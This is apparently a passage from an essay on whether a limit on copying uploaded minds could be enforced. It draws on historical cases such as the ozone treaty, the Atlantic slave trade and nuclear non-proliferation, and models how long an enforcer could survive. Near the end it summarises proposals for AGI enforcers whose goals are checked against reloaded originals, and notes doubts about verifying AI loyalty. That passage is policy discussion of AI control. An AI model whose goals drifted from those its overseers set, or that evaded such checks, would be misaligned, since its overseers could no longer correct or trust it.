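The International Tin Agreement is a closer parallel in this respect, because governments ran it openly. From 1956, its manager bought tin when the price was low, and member countries limited their exports when necessary. The agreement supported the price for almost thirty years, far longer than a typical cartel. But high prices encouraged production in countries outside the agreement, including Brazil, and it failed in 1985 when the manager ran out of money to buy the excess tin. Opening a tin mine takes years, so the members had plenty of warning.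 A country outside an agreement on copying could increase its output much faster.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, describes a more hopeful case in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to an enthusiastic summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns had prevailed over swords on Japanese battlefields by 1575, and Japanese weapons were arguably better than European ones. But after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two hundred years, until an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. The reviewer called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

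If Perrin was right, Tokugawa Japan gave up guns and took them back only when an outsider forced it to. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy explains that the case interests people who think about nuclear disarmament because Japan was about as near to a closed system as a complex society can get. Other countries have almost eliminated guns within their borders, but the rest of the world kept them. Japan's isolation also makes the case look like a small-scale test of Bostrom's claim that a power without rivals can safely restrain itself.

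Historians of Japan say that the Japanese never gave up their guns. Enomoto (2018) collects their objections in *Giving Up the Gun?* In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order villagers to surrender their weapons. The first article of his order included firearms, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords. Officials cared mainly about who could carry a sword in public, because swords distinguished warriors from everyone else. Other orders expressly allowed villagers to keep guns for hunting boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops.

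Local records list many of these guns. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase of a third at a time when, by Perrin's account, Japan was giving up guns. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the villages there had 586 by 1836. Villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while its warriors had 200.

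Warriors also kept using guns, though rarely in battle. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, describes firearms in processions, weddings and funerals, where they displayed the power of the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and of the regional lords. Schools taught marksmanship as a martial art, and gunsmiths continued to work. Lauro accepts that the Japanese made fewer guns and that their military technology declined, which he attributes to a lack of wars, government restrictions and limited contact with foreigners.

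Peace probably explains much of why the effort to build better weapons lapsed. A regional lord who invested in improved guns would have gained little unless he meant to rebel, and the shogunate made rebellion difficult by requiring lords to spend alternate years in its capital. An authority that kept perfect peace would remove most of the reason for an arms race, but copying uploads would still be profitable.

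The end of the story supports Perrin better than the middle does. According to *Japan and the World, 1450-1770*, Japan's rulers tried to regulate foreign contact to their own advantage, sometimes very firmly, but the country was not uniquely isolated. Dutch merchants traded at Nagasaki throughout the period. But for two centuries the rulers did not have to face a foreign navy willing to use force. Within months of the arrival of Perry's ships, the shogunate lifted its 1630s ban on building large ships. The shogunate fell in 1867, and by 1873 its successors had created a modern army.

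The ban on large ships is a better parallel to a limit on copying than what happened to guns, because it was a real prohibition that the shogunate enforced across the whole country and regional lords could not easily evade. It lasted more than two hundred years and ended almost as soon as a stronger outsider arrived, as Bostrom's argument predicts for a local limit. A global limit would have no outsiders to threaten it, at least on Earth, though a member that copied in secret could become one.

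Unrest within Japan also caused change, while the foreign threat was still distant. From the 1840s, before Perry came, masterless samurai and other disorderly groups were alarming officials, and people began to treat village guns as weapons instead of farm tools.

Perrin also wrote that the Japanese had proved that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". In *A Giant Step Back*, the historian Watt (1979) wrote that he enjoyed the book but could not see how the event proved that at all. His objection would apply to copying too, because even if a limit lasted for centuries, people would need separate evidence that it had made their lives better.

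Enomoto reports that David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, accepts Perrin's account but says that Japan could remove its guns only because it was an isolated island under a totalitarian dictatorship. The village records undermine Kopel's argument as well. The government had great power over its people and few foreign distractions, yet it left them thousands of guns because farmers needed them.

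### Pirated software and music

Only the last of these cases involves literal copying. Hanson expected illicit copying of uploads to be a big problem, as it already was for software in 1994. He thought uploads might protect themselves by living in physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. Without strong cryptography, they might also refuse to travel as data.

Software and music companies want laws against piracy enforced, as victims of mind theft would want laws against that enforced, and they have spent heavily on catching offenders. People who copied themselves by agreement would not complain to the police, so the record of piracy probably overstates how well a limit on copying minds could work.

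Music companies won many of their court cases over file sharing but did not stop it. Napster, the first popular service for sharing music files, appeared in 1999 and closed in 2001 after losing in court, but its users moved to other services. From 2003, the American record industry took legal action against roughly 35,000 people before giving up mass lawsuits in 2008. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by about 40 percent between 1999 and 2014, partly because of piracy.

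In April 2009, a new Swedish law made it easier to identify people who shared files illegally. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with its neighbours and found that internet traffic fell by about 16 percent, while music sales rose by roughly a third in the first six months. After that, the effects almost disappeared, probably because the authorities brought so few cases that people learned the risk was smaller than they had expected. An inspectorate for uploads might similarly reduce illegal copying at first, then lose its effect if it rarely brought cases.

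The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, estimated that 37 percent of the software installed on personal computers worldwide in 2017 was unlicensed. The share was about 15 percent in the United States and about 90 percent in Libya. The group had an interest in high figures and relied partly on surveys, so the differences between countries are more informative than the exact numbers. Those differences suggest that effective courts and wealthier customers can keep piracy fairly low without ending it.

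Partial enforcement could still protect wages to a surprising extent. Suppose the law allows 1,000 contract lawyers, and a share u of all the lawyers at work are illicit copies. The total is then 1,000 / (1 − u), and the wage formula from the earlier example becomes

wage = 100 × (1 − u)^0.5

| Share of lawyers who are illicit copies | Lawyers at work | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
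| 15 percent | 1,176 | 92 |
| 37 percent | 1,587 | 79 |
| 90 percent | 10,000 | 32 |

If piracy were at the American level, lawyers would lose only 8 percent of their pay. Even at the Libyan level, they would earn twice the 15 a day they would earn under free copying. But because uploads could sell their work across borders, one large country that tolerated illicit copies could push wages everywhere towards those in the bottom row.

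An illicit upload is easier to find than a stolen song because it has to keep running to earn anything, while a song can sit on a disk for years. But stealing a song saves perhaps a dollar, and the $90 a day from an illicit copy of a lawyer would attract organised businesses as well as curious teenagers.

The music industry eventually recovered through subscription services, which offered almost every song for a small monthly fee, and many people stopped pirating music. By the early 2020s, worldwide revenue, unadjusted for inflation, had passed its old peak. Those enforcing a limit on copying uploaded minds could not use the same remedy, because making legal copies cheap and plentiful would defeat the purpose of the limit.

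## Historical cases in which a profitable practice stayed restricted

Music companies could not stop people from copying songs, but some restrictions have lasted for decades even though people could gain by breaking them. Assadi mentions four: national bans on human cloning, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, nuclear inspections and a fishery in Turkey. Hanson's 1994 essay gives no example of lasting restraint. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which neither discusses, is also useful because one powerful state did most of the enforcing and paid most of the cost.

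### Human cloning and gene editing

Reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person, is the closest of these cases in subject to copying uploads. Governments acted early. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell, and dozens of countries have since banned using similar methods to make a child.

No binding worldwide treaty requires countries to ban human reproductive cloning. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, but the negotiators could not agree on whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Talks on copying uploaded minds could stall similarly if states that all opposed unlimited copying disagreed about, say, copies that ran for only an hour.

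People appear to have complied with the bans on human reproductive cloning for almost thirty years, across very different legal systems. No violation has been confirmed. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced the child or a DNA test.

But few people have much reason to clone a child. A clone of a contract lawyer would be a baby who knew no law, so an employer would gain nothing by paying for one. Infertile couples can usually turn to IVF, donors or adoption. Cloning is also dangerous. When researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys, they transferred embryos into 63 surrogates to get four live births, and two of the newborns soon died.

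The United States offers a rough test of whether the bans matter, because neither federal law nor the law in many states prohibits reproductive cloning. The Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt, which may deter clinics, but they show little sign of wanting to try. Horse breeders, by contrast, do clone winning animals. In 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major final riding six clones of the same mare. Because an uploaded lawyer could start work at once, the incentive to copy one would be closer to the incentive to clone a polo horse than to clone a child.

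Hanson has asked why competing countries so often restrict the same technologies. In Overcoming Bias' *The World Forager Elite*, he points out that if one country gives up an advantage, others should be more eager to take it. He and Assadi both use the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. Hanson suggests that major powers may have pressed others to be careful because reactor technology is close to weapons technology, and that the scale of the industry limits how many countries could adopt a different policy. The second explanation would apply to uploads only while each one needed thousands of chips.

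Gene editing is a better test than cloning, because someone did break the rules. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. A journalist had found the trial in a public registry just before the announcement. Several foreign scientists had known about the work or suspected it and had said nothing in public, so a violation can go unreported even when several people know about it.

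China's guidelines already prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos but set no criminal penalty. A Shenzhen court instead convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos, but Russia's health ministry called the plans premature and he did not go ahead.

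Nobody has announced another such birth since. He gained notoriety, and his punishment probably made imitation less attractive, but its effect is hard to separate from that of doubts about safety. Those doubts may not last. In 2025 American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, set out to research embryo editing. If editing becomes safe enough to give children an advantage that parents will pay for, the restraint will come under serious commercial pressure for the first time.

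### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and useful chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but they damaged the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit them, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The parties have ended about 99 percent of their production and use of the chemicals the treaty controls.

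The gain they gave up was small. Manufacturers found other coolants, and many spray cans needed only a different propellant. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later highlighted American government estimates from the time that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. On these estimates, the United States did better by giving up CFCs regardless of what other countries did, unlike states A and B in the table of payoffs, which each did better by copying minds regardless of the other's choice.

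Poorer countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to cover the poorer countries' additional costs. Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these trade measures made each country want to join as long as enough others did.

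Suppose a country saves 5 by staying out of a treaty, and would lose 20 if every other country refused to trade with it. If the loss is proportional to the share of countries that have joined, staying out loses the country more than it saves once more than a quarter have joined. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, a rule that got it past any such threshold quickly.

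A similar rule might lead states to sign an agreement on copying, but keeping them in it would be hard. If the gain from leaving started at 5 and doubled every 14 months, it would reach 20 after 28 months. Even a trade ban by every other country would then no longer outweigh the gain.

The treaty has survived at least one serious breach. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from an environmental group found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical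 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government denied that the problem was as large as reported, but it stepped up inspections and closed illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level. No other state had to punish China, whose government had little to gain by protecting a few foam makers and would have hurt its reputation by doing so.

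CFC-11 escapes into an atmosphere that any country can sample and stays there for decades, so a secret factory leaves a trace abroad. Even so, about six years passed between the start of the increase in emissions and its reversal. The extra emissions were only a few percent of the global peak in the 1980s, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay. Inspectors looking for secret copying of uploads could not count on evidence that is so easy to collect, and a hidden upload economy that doubled every 14 months would grow about 35-fold in six years.

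### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, although British ships had recently been carrying 52 percent of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, describes Britain's later campaign against the trade as the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. It estimates that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of their income between 1975 and 1996.

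Enforcement was a small part of this, with the navy, diplomats and courts costing about 0.05 percent of national income a year. Most of the rest was lost business, including 0.55 percent from the slave trade itself and 0.54 percent from lower exports to the British West Indies. (The items in Kaufmann and Pape's table add up to 1.95 percent, slightly more than their stated total of 1.78.) Inspectors enforcing a limit on copying might likewise cost much less than the value of the work that the missing copies would have done.

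Britain's limit was local, and for decades other countries took over much of what it gave up. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Traders carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850, about a third fewer than in the 1790s.

The British navy found violators by stopping ships at sea, but in peacetime international law required it to get each country's permission to search merchant ships under that country's flag. Slave traders switched to flags the navy still couldn't search, often that of the United States. Britain negotiated treaties that let each side search the other's ships and set up joint courts to try the crews. It also sought the right to condemn a ship that was clearly equipped to carry slaves, even if none were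 on board. A treaty on copying could similarly penalise anyone who secretly assembled the hardware to run uploads, even if no illegal copy had been found.

Britain had the strongest navy in the world, but this helped it most against weak countries. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845. In 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there, and Brazil soon enforced its own ban on importing slaves. But French anger over searches forced Britain to suspend their agreement in 1845, and American protests made it back down in 1841 and again in 1858. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war. An alliance that policed copying might likewise be able to coerce a small defector but have to bargain with a large one.

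Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade. Cuba, the last major importer, banned the trade in 1867, and the British navy disbanded its West Africa Squadron two years later. The trade has not returned, partly because the countries that had bought slaves went on to abolish slavery itself. People enforcing a limit on copying uploaded minds could not expect their work to end this way, because employers would still want cheap labour.

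The campaign lasted because a determined group of voters could punish governments that abandoned it. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, made up about 21 percent of the electorate after the reforms of 1832, while the gap between the two main parties in the elections from 1835 to 1857 was 4 to 16 percent of the vote. Many Dissenters saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that was endangering England's soul, so material losses mattered less to them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology best explained who wanted to keep them.

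British voters were less willing to keep paying more for sugar. Britain had kept out slave-grown sugar with higher duties, which cost consumers at least £5 million a year, but Parliament equalised the duties in 1846. Brazil and Cuba then produced much more sugar, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 people a year. A country that banned copying uploads at home but bought cheap work from uploads abroad would similarly encourage copying there.

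*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* takes a more sceptical view of the campaign and concludes that liberal states should use force sparingly, though the alternatives are unlikely to be easy. The campaign shows that a rich country can accept a large economic loss for sixty years, and Kaufmann and Pape note that Britain persisted even as the costs rose. But the loss averaged less than 2 percent of national income a year. If copying uploads would double a country's output every 14 months, a country that refused to copy them would be giving up about half its potential output after little more than a year.

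### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Four countries had the bomb when he spoke. Nine have it in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed having it. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

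Almost every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It allows five members to keep nuclear weapons, while the rest promise not to acquire any. The nuclear states accepted a duty to pursue disarmament, but they still have their weapons. A limit on copying might need a similar bargain with any states that had already made many uploads, and the other states might resent it as much as non-nuclear states resent the treaty.

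The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states are keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it and install cameras. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly beside sites they had been visiting. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Accepting it is voluntary. If the agency finds a violation, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force entry or punish the state itself.

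North Korea shows how little detection may achieve on its own. In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Years of threats and negotiation followed, including a deal that froze its reactors for a time. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Heavy sanctions have made the country poorer, but it has kept its weapons. Other governments had 14 years' warning before the test but did not stop it, mainly because North Korea could have done terrible damage to South Korea in a war.

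Punishment for acquiring nuclear weapons has varied widely. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so didn't violate it, but several countries imposed sanctions after its 1998 nuclear tests. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within a few years, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to resume nuclear trade with India because they wanted better relations and more business with it. A state that broke a limit on copying uploads could expect similar leniency if its economy was growing rapidly.

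Iran remained in the treaty but enriched uranium well beyond what its power stations needed. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. That month Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The attacks damaged the programme but also made it harder to monitor, because Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and inspectors lost track of much of the uranium. The system weakened further in February 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired.

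The small number of nuclear states is still a considerable success, but the treaty is only part of the reason. The United States protected many of its allies, which reduced their need for a bomb, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Many other states never had much use for one. A bomb may make a country safer or more influential, but it is expensive and earns nothing towards the next one, whereas an upload could earn enough to pay for another copy.

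The treaty can also survive a few failures. North Korea's weapons, for example, have not forced most other countries to build their own. A limit on copying, however, might fail if even one large participant broke it.

### The fishers of Alanya

The fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, had no powerful enforcer. In the early 1970s about a hundred fishers worked there, mostly in small boats, and quarrelled over the best places to set their nets. After years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of numbered fishing spots, spaced far enough apart that one boat's nets would not block fish from reaching the next spot.

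Each September the fishers drew lots for their starting positions. According to Elinor Ostrom, every boat then moved one spot east each day until January, and one spot west each day after that. Because the fish migrated along the coast during the season, the change of direction gave everyone a fair chance at them.

The rotation made cheating easy to notice. A fisher with a poor spot might want to take a good one, but the fisher whose turn it was would be there at dawn, because nobody wanted to waste a good day. Nobody had to pay for patrols, since the person who stood to lose from the cheating was there to catch it. The others would support him because they would want the same help on their own good days. The fishers settled the few disputes that arose, often in the local coffeehouse, and an offender had to go on living among people who knew what he had done.

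This was possible because there were only a hundred fishers, who could recognise one another's boats and remember who had cheated. If thousands of strangers had worked the same coast, a fisher who lost his spot might not have known whom to blame.

Cheating also brought only one day's better catch, and a fisher could not use that catch to acquire a hundred more boats within a month. Ostrom relied on fieldwork that Fikret Berkes published in 1986, when the system had been running for more than a decade. That is a short record compared with some Swiss and Japanese commons, which have lasted for centuries.

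The case is also less like a limit on copying than it first appears. Assadi says the fishers limited the number of licences to prevent overfishing. But in Ostrom's account, the list included every licensed fisher in the town, and the rotation decided where each of them fished without capping the catch. The rotation shared out the good places, which is easier to agree on than a rule that leaves everyone producing less.

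A copying agreement could imitate the fishers' rotation if uploads could run only in shared data centres, each with a fixed number of places. An extra copy would have to take somebody's place, and whoever lost it would complain. This would not stop someone with private hardware, just as the rotation would not have stopped a boat from fishing an unlisted stretch of coast.

### How copying compares

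All these cases except Alanya involved many countries, and all date from roughly the past 220 years. Assadi gives two reasons to be careful about drawing lessons from this period. People have been living well above subsistence, so societies could do without some advantages. Technology has also changed conditions too quickly for any one way of organising a society to displace the others. He thinks competition could regain its force if growth stopped or technology stabilised.

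Uploads might bring back those pressures even while technology was still changing. Restraints in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries may have survived partly because their opponents could not multiply within months.

The table compares the cases with copying. Its last row assumes that uploads can do most paid work at a competitive price.

| Case | Gain from breaking the restraint | Visibility of a breach | Parties | Substitutes | Dominant enforcer |
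|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small, and mostly personal | Low, unless someone announces a birth | Dozens of countries with their own bans | IVF, donors and adoption | None |
| Ozone treaty | A modest saving on materials | High, because the gases spread through the air | Every UN member | Cheap and widely available | None, but members controlled most of the trade |
| Atlantic slave trade | Large profits from slaves and sugar | Moderate at sea, but traders could change flags | About half a dozen main trading powers | Free labour, at a higher cost | Britain, though it could not coerce France or the United States |
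| Nuclear weapons | Security and influence, at considerable expense | Moderate, because making the fuel takes large plants | Almost every state | Protection by a nuclear ally | The United States and, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union |
| Alanya fishery | One day's better catch | Very high | About 100 fishers | Waiting for one's own turn at a good spot | None |
| Copying uploads | Output that might double every year or two | High while an upload needs thousands of chips, low once it needs about a hundred | Every state able to run uploads, and more as hardware gets cheaper | Other AI, which would not protect wages | None, unless the leading powers act together |

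## Whether an enforcer could last as long as the limit must

Japan's rulers kept their ban on large ships for just over two hundred years, and some village commons have lasted longer. But a limit meant to stop selection from reshaping people would have to last indefinitely, and even a very stable government would eventually fail to enforce it unless the government kept becoming more stable.

### How the yearly risk adds up

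If an enforcer has the same chance h of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. With a tenth of that yearly risk, it would have about the same chances of lasting 10,000 and 100,000 years.

When an enforcer's yearly risk of collapse changes over time but stays small, its chance of survival is roughly e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly risks. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year in the first century and halves every century after that, H is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2. The chance of never collapsing is then e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent.

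| Yearly risk of collapse | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Never collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 percent | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 percent in the first century, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 75% | 60% | 38% | 0 |
| 0.1 percent, halving every century | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| The same, but never below one in a million | 82% | 81% | 30% | 0 |

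In the second row the risk falls towards zero, but collapse is still eventually certain, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The last row shows the effect of a small danger that nobody can remove. The starting risk also matters a great deal. If it were 1 percent a year and halved every century, the chance of never collapsing would be only 14 percent.

Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years, break up into competing states, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth remains habitable. If Earth has 500 million habitable years left, a million is 0.2 percent of them. Assadi is concerned with what shapes most of the future, and by that measure a million years of restraint would be a brief interruption, though people who lived under the limit might still consider a million good years a success.

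### What could make the risk fall

Bostrom considers how a singleton that had settled space could enforce its laws for millions of years. He suggests giving every settler a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws, one of which would require any new mind to share that desire. Checks on new minds would have to become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of a defection approached zero.

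That may not be enough if the number of new minds is growing. Suppose people create a billion minds in the first century, and each has a one in a trillion chance of being a defector whom the checks miss. The expected number of such defectors is 0.001. If each century produces ten times as many new minds as the one before, but the checks become only five times as good, that number doubles every century and reaches about 1 in the eleventh century. If the checks become twenty times as good each century, it halves every century, and the expected total for all time is 0.002. A limit on copying would help by keeping the number of new minds down. Repeating a check would not help with a defect that the check misses every time.

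Minds that pass the checks can still change later. Bostrom therefore suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload gives agents it trusts the power to reverse changes to its mind. One of these agents could be a copy of the upload from before the change. A ban on copying would forbid running both at once, but the upload could pause while its earlier self examined the results.

Preserving the text of a law should be easier than preserving loyalty to it. Assadi notes that books can be lost or destroyed, whereas digital systems can correct their own errors. Suppose an archive keeps seven copies of a law in different places, and each has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted before the next inspection. If archivists always restore the majority version, they will fail only when at least four copies are corrupted, which happens about once in 3 million inspections, provided no single disaster or saboteur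 reaches several sites.

The meaning of the law would be harder to preserve. A ban on running a second instance of an upload might be clear at first but useless once uploads could merge or run parts of their minds separately. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that AGI could overcome this problem. They think AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed statements of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

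In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such an institution might work. A dominant power would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give that AGI authority over police and military machines. The dominant power would also store copies of the AGI in several places. The working systems would change as they learned, so it would regularly reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

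The original AGI would know nothing about the intervening centuries, so someone would have to brief it on each dispute and could mislead it. If its makers had given it a slightly wrong understanding of the constitution, reloading it would also preserve the mistake. *AGI and lock-in* claims that such institutions would be feasible, not that anyone will successfully build one.

Two rival countries might use the same method to enforce a treaty without a world government. MacAskill says each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. He thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Assadi, however, doubts that future technology will favour honesty over deception.

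Rulers who did not age would need no successors, but this would be a one-time reduction in the enforcer's yearly risk of falling. If that risk were 0.1 percent and disputed successions accounted for half of it, an enforcer without them would still have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

The risk could keep falling for longer if technological surprises gradually ended. MacAskill expects inventions to become rarer as people run out of things to discover, and expects advanced AI to help leaders foresee disasters and avoid mistakes. An enforcer that survived the period of rapid change might then face fewer new threats each century.

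MacAskill also thinks a government could turn a short period of security into a long one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. It would need only 17 such steps to reach a million years. If each step had a 95 percent chance of success, the government would have about a 42 percent chance of getting that far. It would still fail eventually unless later steps became safer. If the chance of failure started at 5 percent and halved at each step, the government would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever.

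### Why the past may be a poor guide

Nothing in politics has ever lasted as long as this limit must, which is a reason to doubt that an enforcer could. MacAskill replies that an unstable period can still end in a lasting state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values precisely, and could not build institutions to carry out their wishes reliably. If technology removes those obstacles, the instability of past governments is weaker evidence that future ones will be unstable.

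MacAskill's argument depends on technology slowing political change until it settles, as friction does to a roulette ball. Technology might do this, but nobody has yet tested any of the methods he describes on a government. He expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by only about a third this century, which would leave a great deal undecided.

MacAskill is also more interested in whether values last than in whether particular regimes do. A limit on copying is more fragile than the values behind it. A society could care about the welfare of uploads for a million years but decide in its second century that the limit no longer served the uploads. An enforcer could also stay in power forever but stop enforcing the limit.

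### What could keep the risk high

The enforcers might gradually change their minds, as Bostrom fears that people who value leisure might. Suppose 95 percent of officials support the limit at first, but each century 2 percent of the supporters turn against it and 1 percent of the opponents begin to support it. Nobody would notice much change in an ordinary human lifetime, but supporters would lose their majority after about 4,300 years, and eventually only a third of officials would favour the limit.

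Tomasik expects the values of people in 2500 to look very different from ours. An authority could counter such changes among its officials by restoring them from old backups, as Assadi suggests resetting AGI systems whose goals have drifted. But someone would have to decide whether the officials had drifted or learned something. If most of the officials had come to think the limit was a mistake, few would vote for the reset.

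MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to make their own beliefs unshakeable. Enforcers who did this would never lose their commitment to the limit, but they also could not correct the limit if they had set it at the wrong level or it had begun to do harm.

Another danger is that people who would profit from copying could run more illicit copies for the same money as hardware gets cheaper. In the lawyer example, spending 10,000 a day on hardware would run 1,000 hidden lawyers at the original price of 10 a day each, but 10,000 if the price fell to 1. If inspectors did not improve at the same rate, the yearly risk would rise.

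Profiteers might not need to hide anything if they could change the law. Hanson remarks that large copy families "could find obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures". A quota that let families buy and sell places would make a change in the law more likely, because the families keenest on copying would buy the most places and could then use their members' votes to seek a higher quota. Giving every family the same quota and a single vote, whatever its size, would prevent this, though a rich family might still be able to buy influence.

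If one family did take over, it could use the methods for making enforcement last to keep itself in power. MacAskill expects that people who can design new minds will be able to choose what those minds want, so a dictator might not need surveillance, because the population would sincerely support the regime.

### Settlers beyond the enforcer's reach

An authority that controlled everyone on Earth might still lose control of people who left. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes a wave of settlement in which each ship lands near a star and grows into a colony, which launches more ships towards stars farther out. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only the settlers who can sustain the highest average speed will stay near the front.

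Suppose each step outward covers 10 light-years and takes 100 years. Crossing our galaxy would take roughly 10,000 steps, so settlers who spent one extra year at every stop on anything besides expansion would fall 10,000 years behind. Faster settlers would have claimed the stars ahead of them long before then. Selection would therefore favour haste at the frontier even if everyone behind it obeyed a limit on copying.

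Hanson later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the settlers' behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races* points out that his earlier model assumes short trips and many generations, which give selection plenty of time to work. Ships that travelled much farther before stopping would produce few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. MacAskill cites estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If so, an authority that controlled the first wave of launches could put its rules on every ship.

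A rule would be very hard to enforce on a ship that had already left without permission. Suppose a ship leaves at 99 percent of the speed of light and the authorities send another after it a year later at 99.9 percent. The pursuers would need 110 years to catch up. If both ships had the same top speed, they never would. If a colony 1,000 light-years away began copying freely, the news would take 1,000 years to reach Earth, and a response would take at least another 1,000 to arrive. This is why Bostrom wants the settlers themselves to have the desire to obey.

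The number of colonies makes an enforcer's task harder. If there were a billion settled star systems, and each had a one in a billion chance of breaking the limit in a given year, about one would break it every year. How much that mattered would depend on whether the defector could spread. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, a defector's neighbours could resist conquest but could not stop it from copying minds at home. The defector could also race for any stars that nobody owned, so containing it would be easiest after people had claimed them all.

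Even if all humans obeyed the limit, an enforcer that lasted long enough would have a fair chance of meeting alien rivals who had never agreed to it. MacAskill puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe, if life on Earth died out, at around 50 percent. Assadi credits Finnveden with pointing out that the problem of competition returns every time civilisations from different planets meet.

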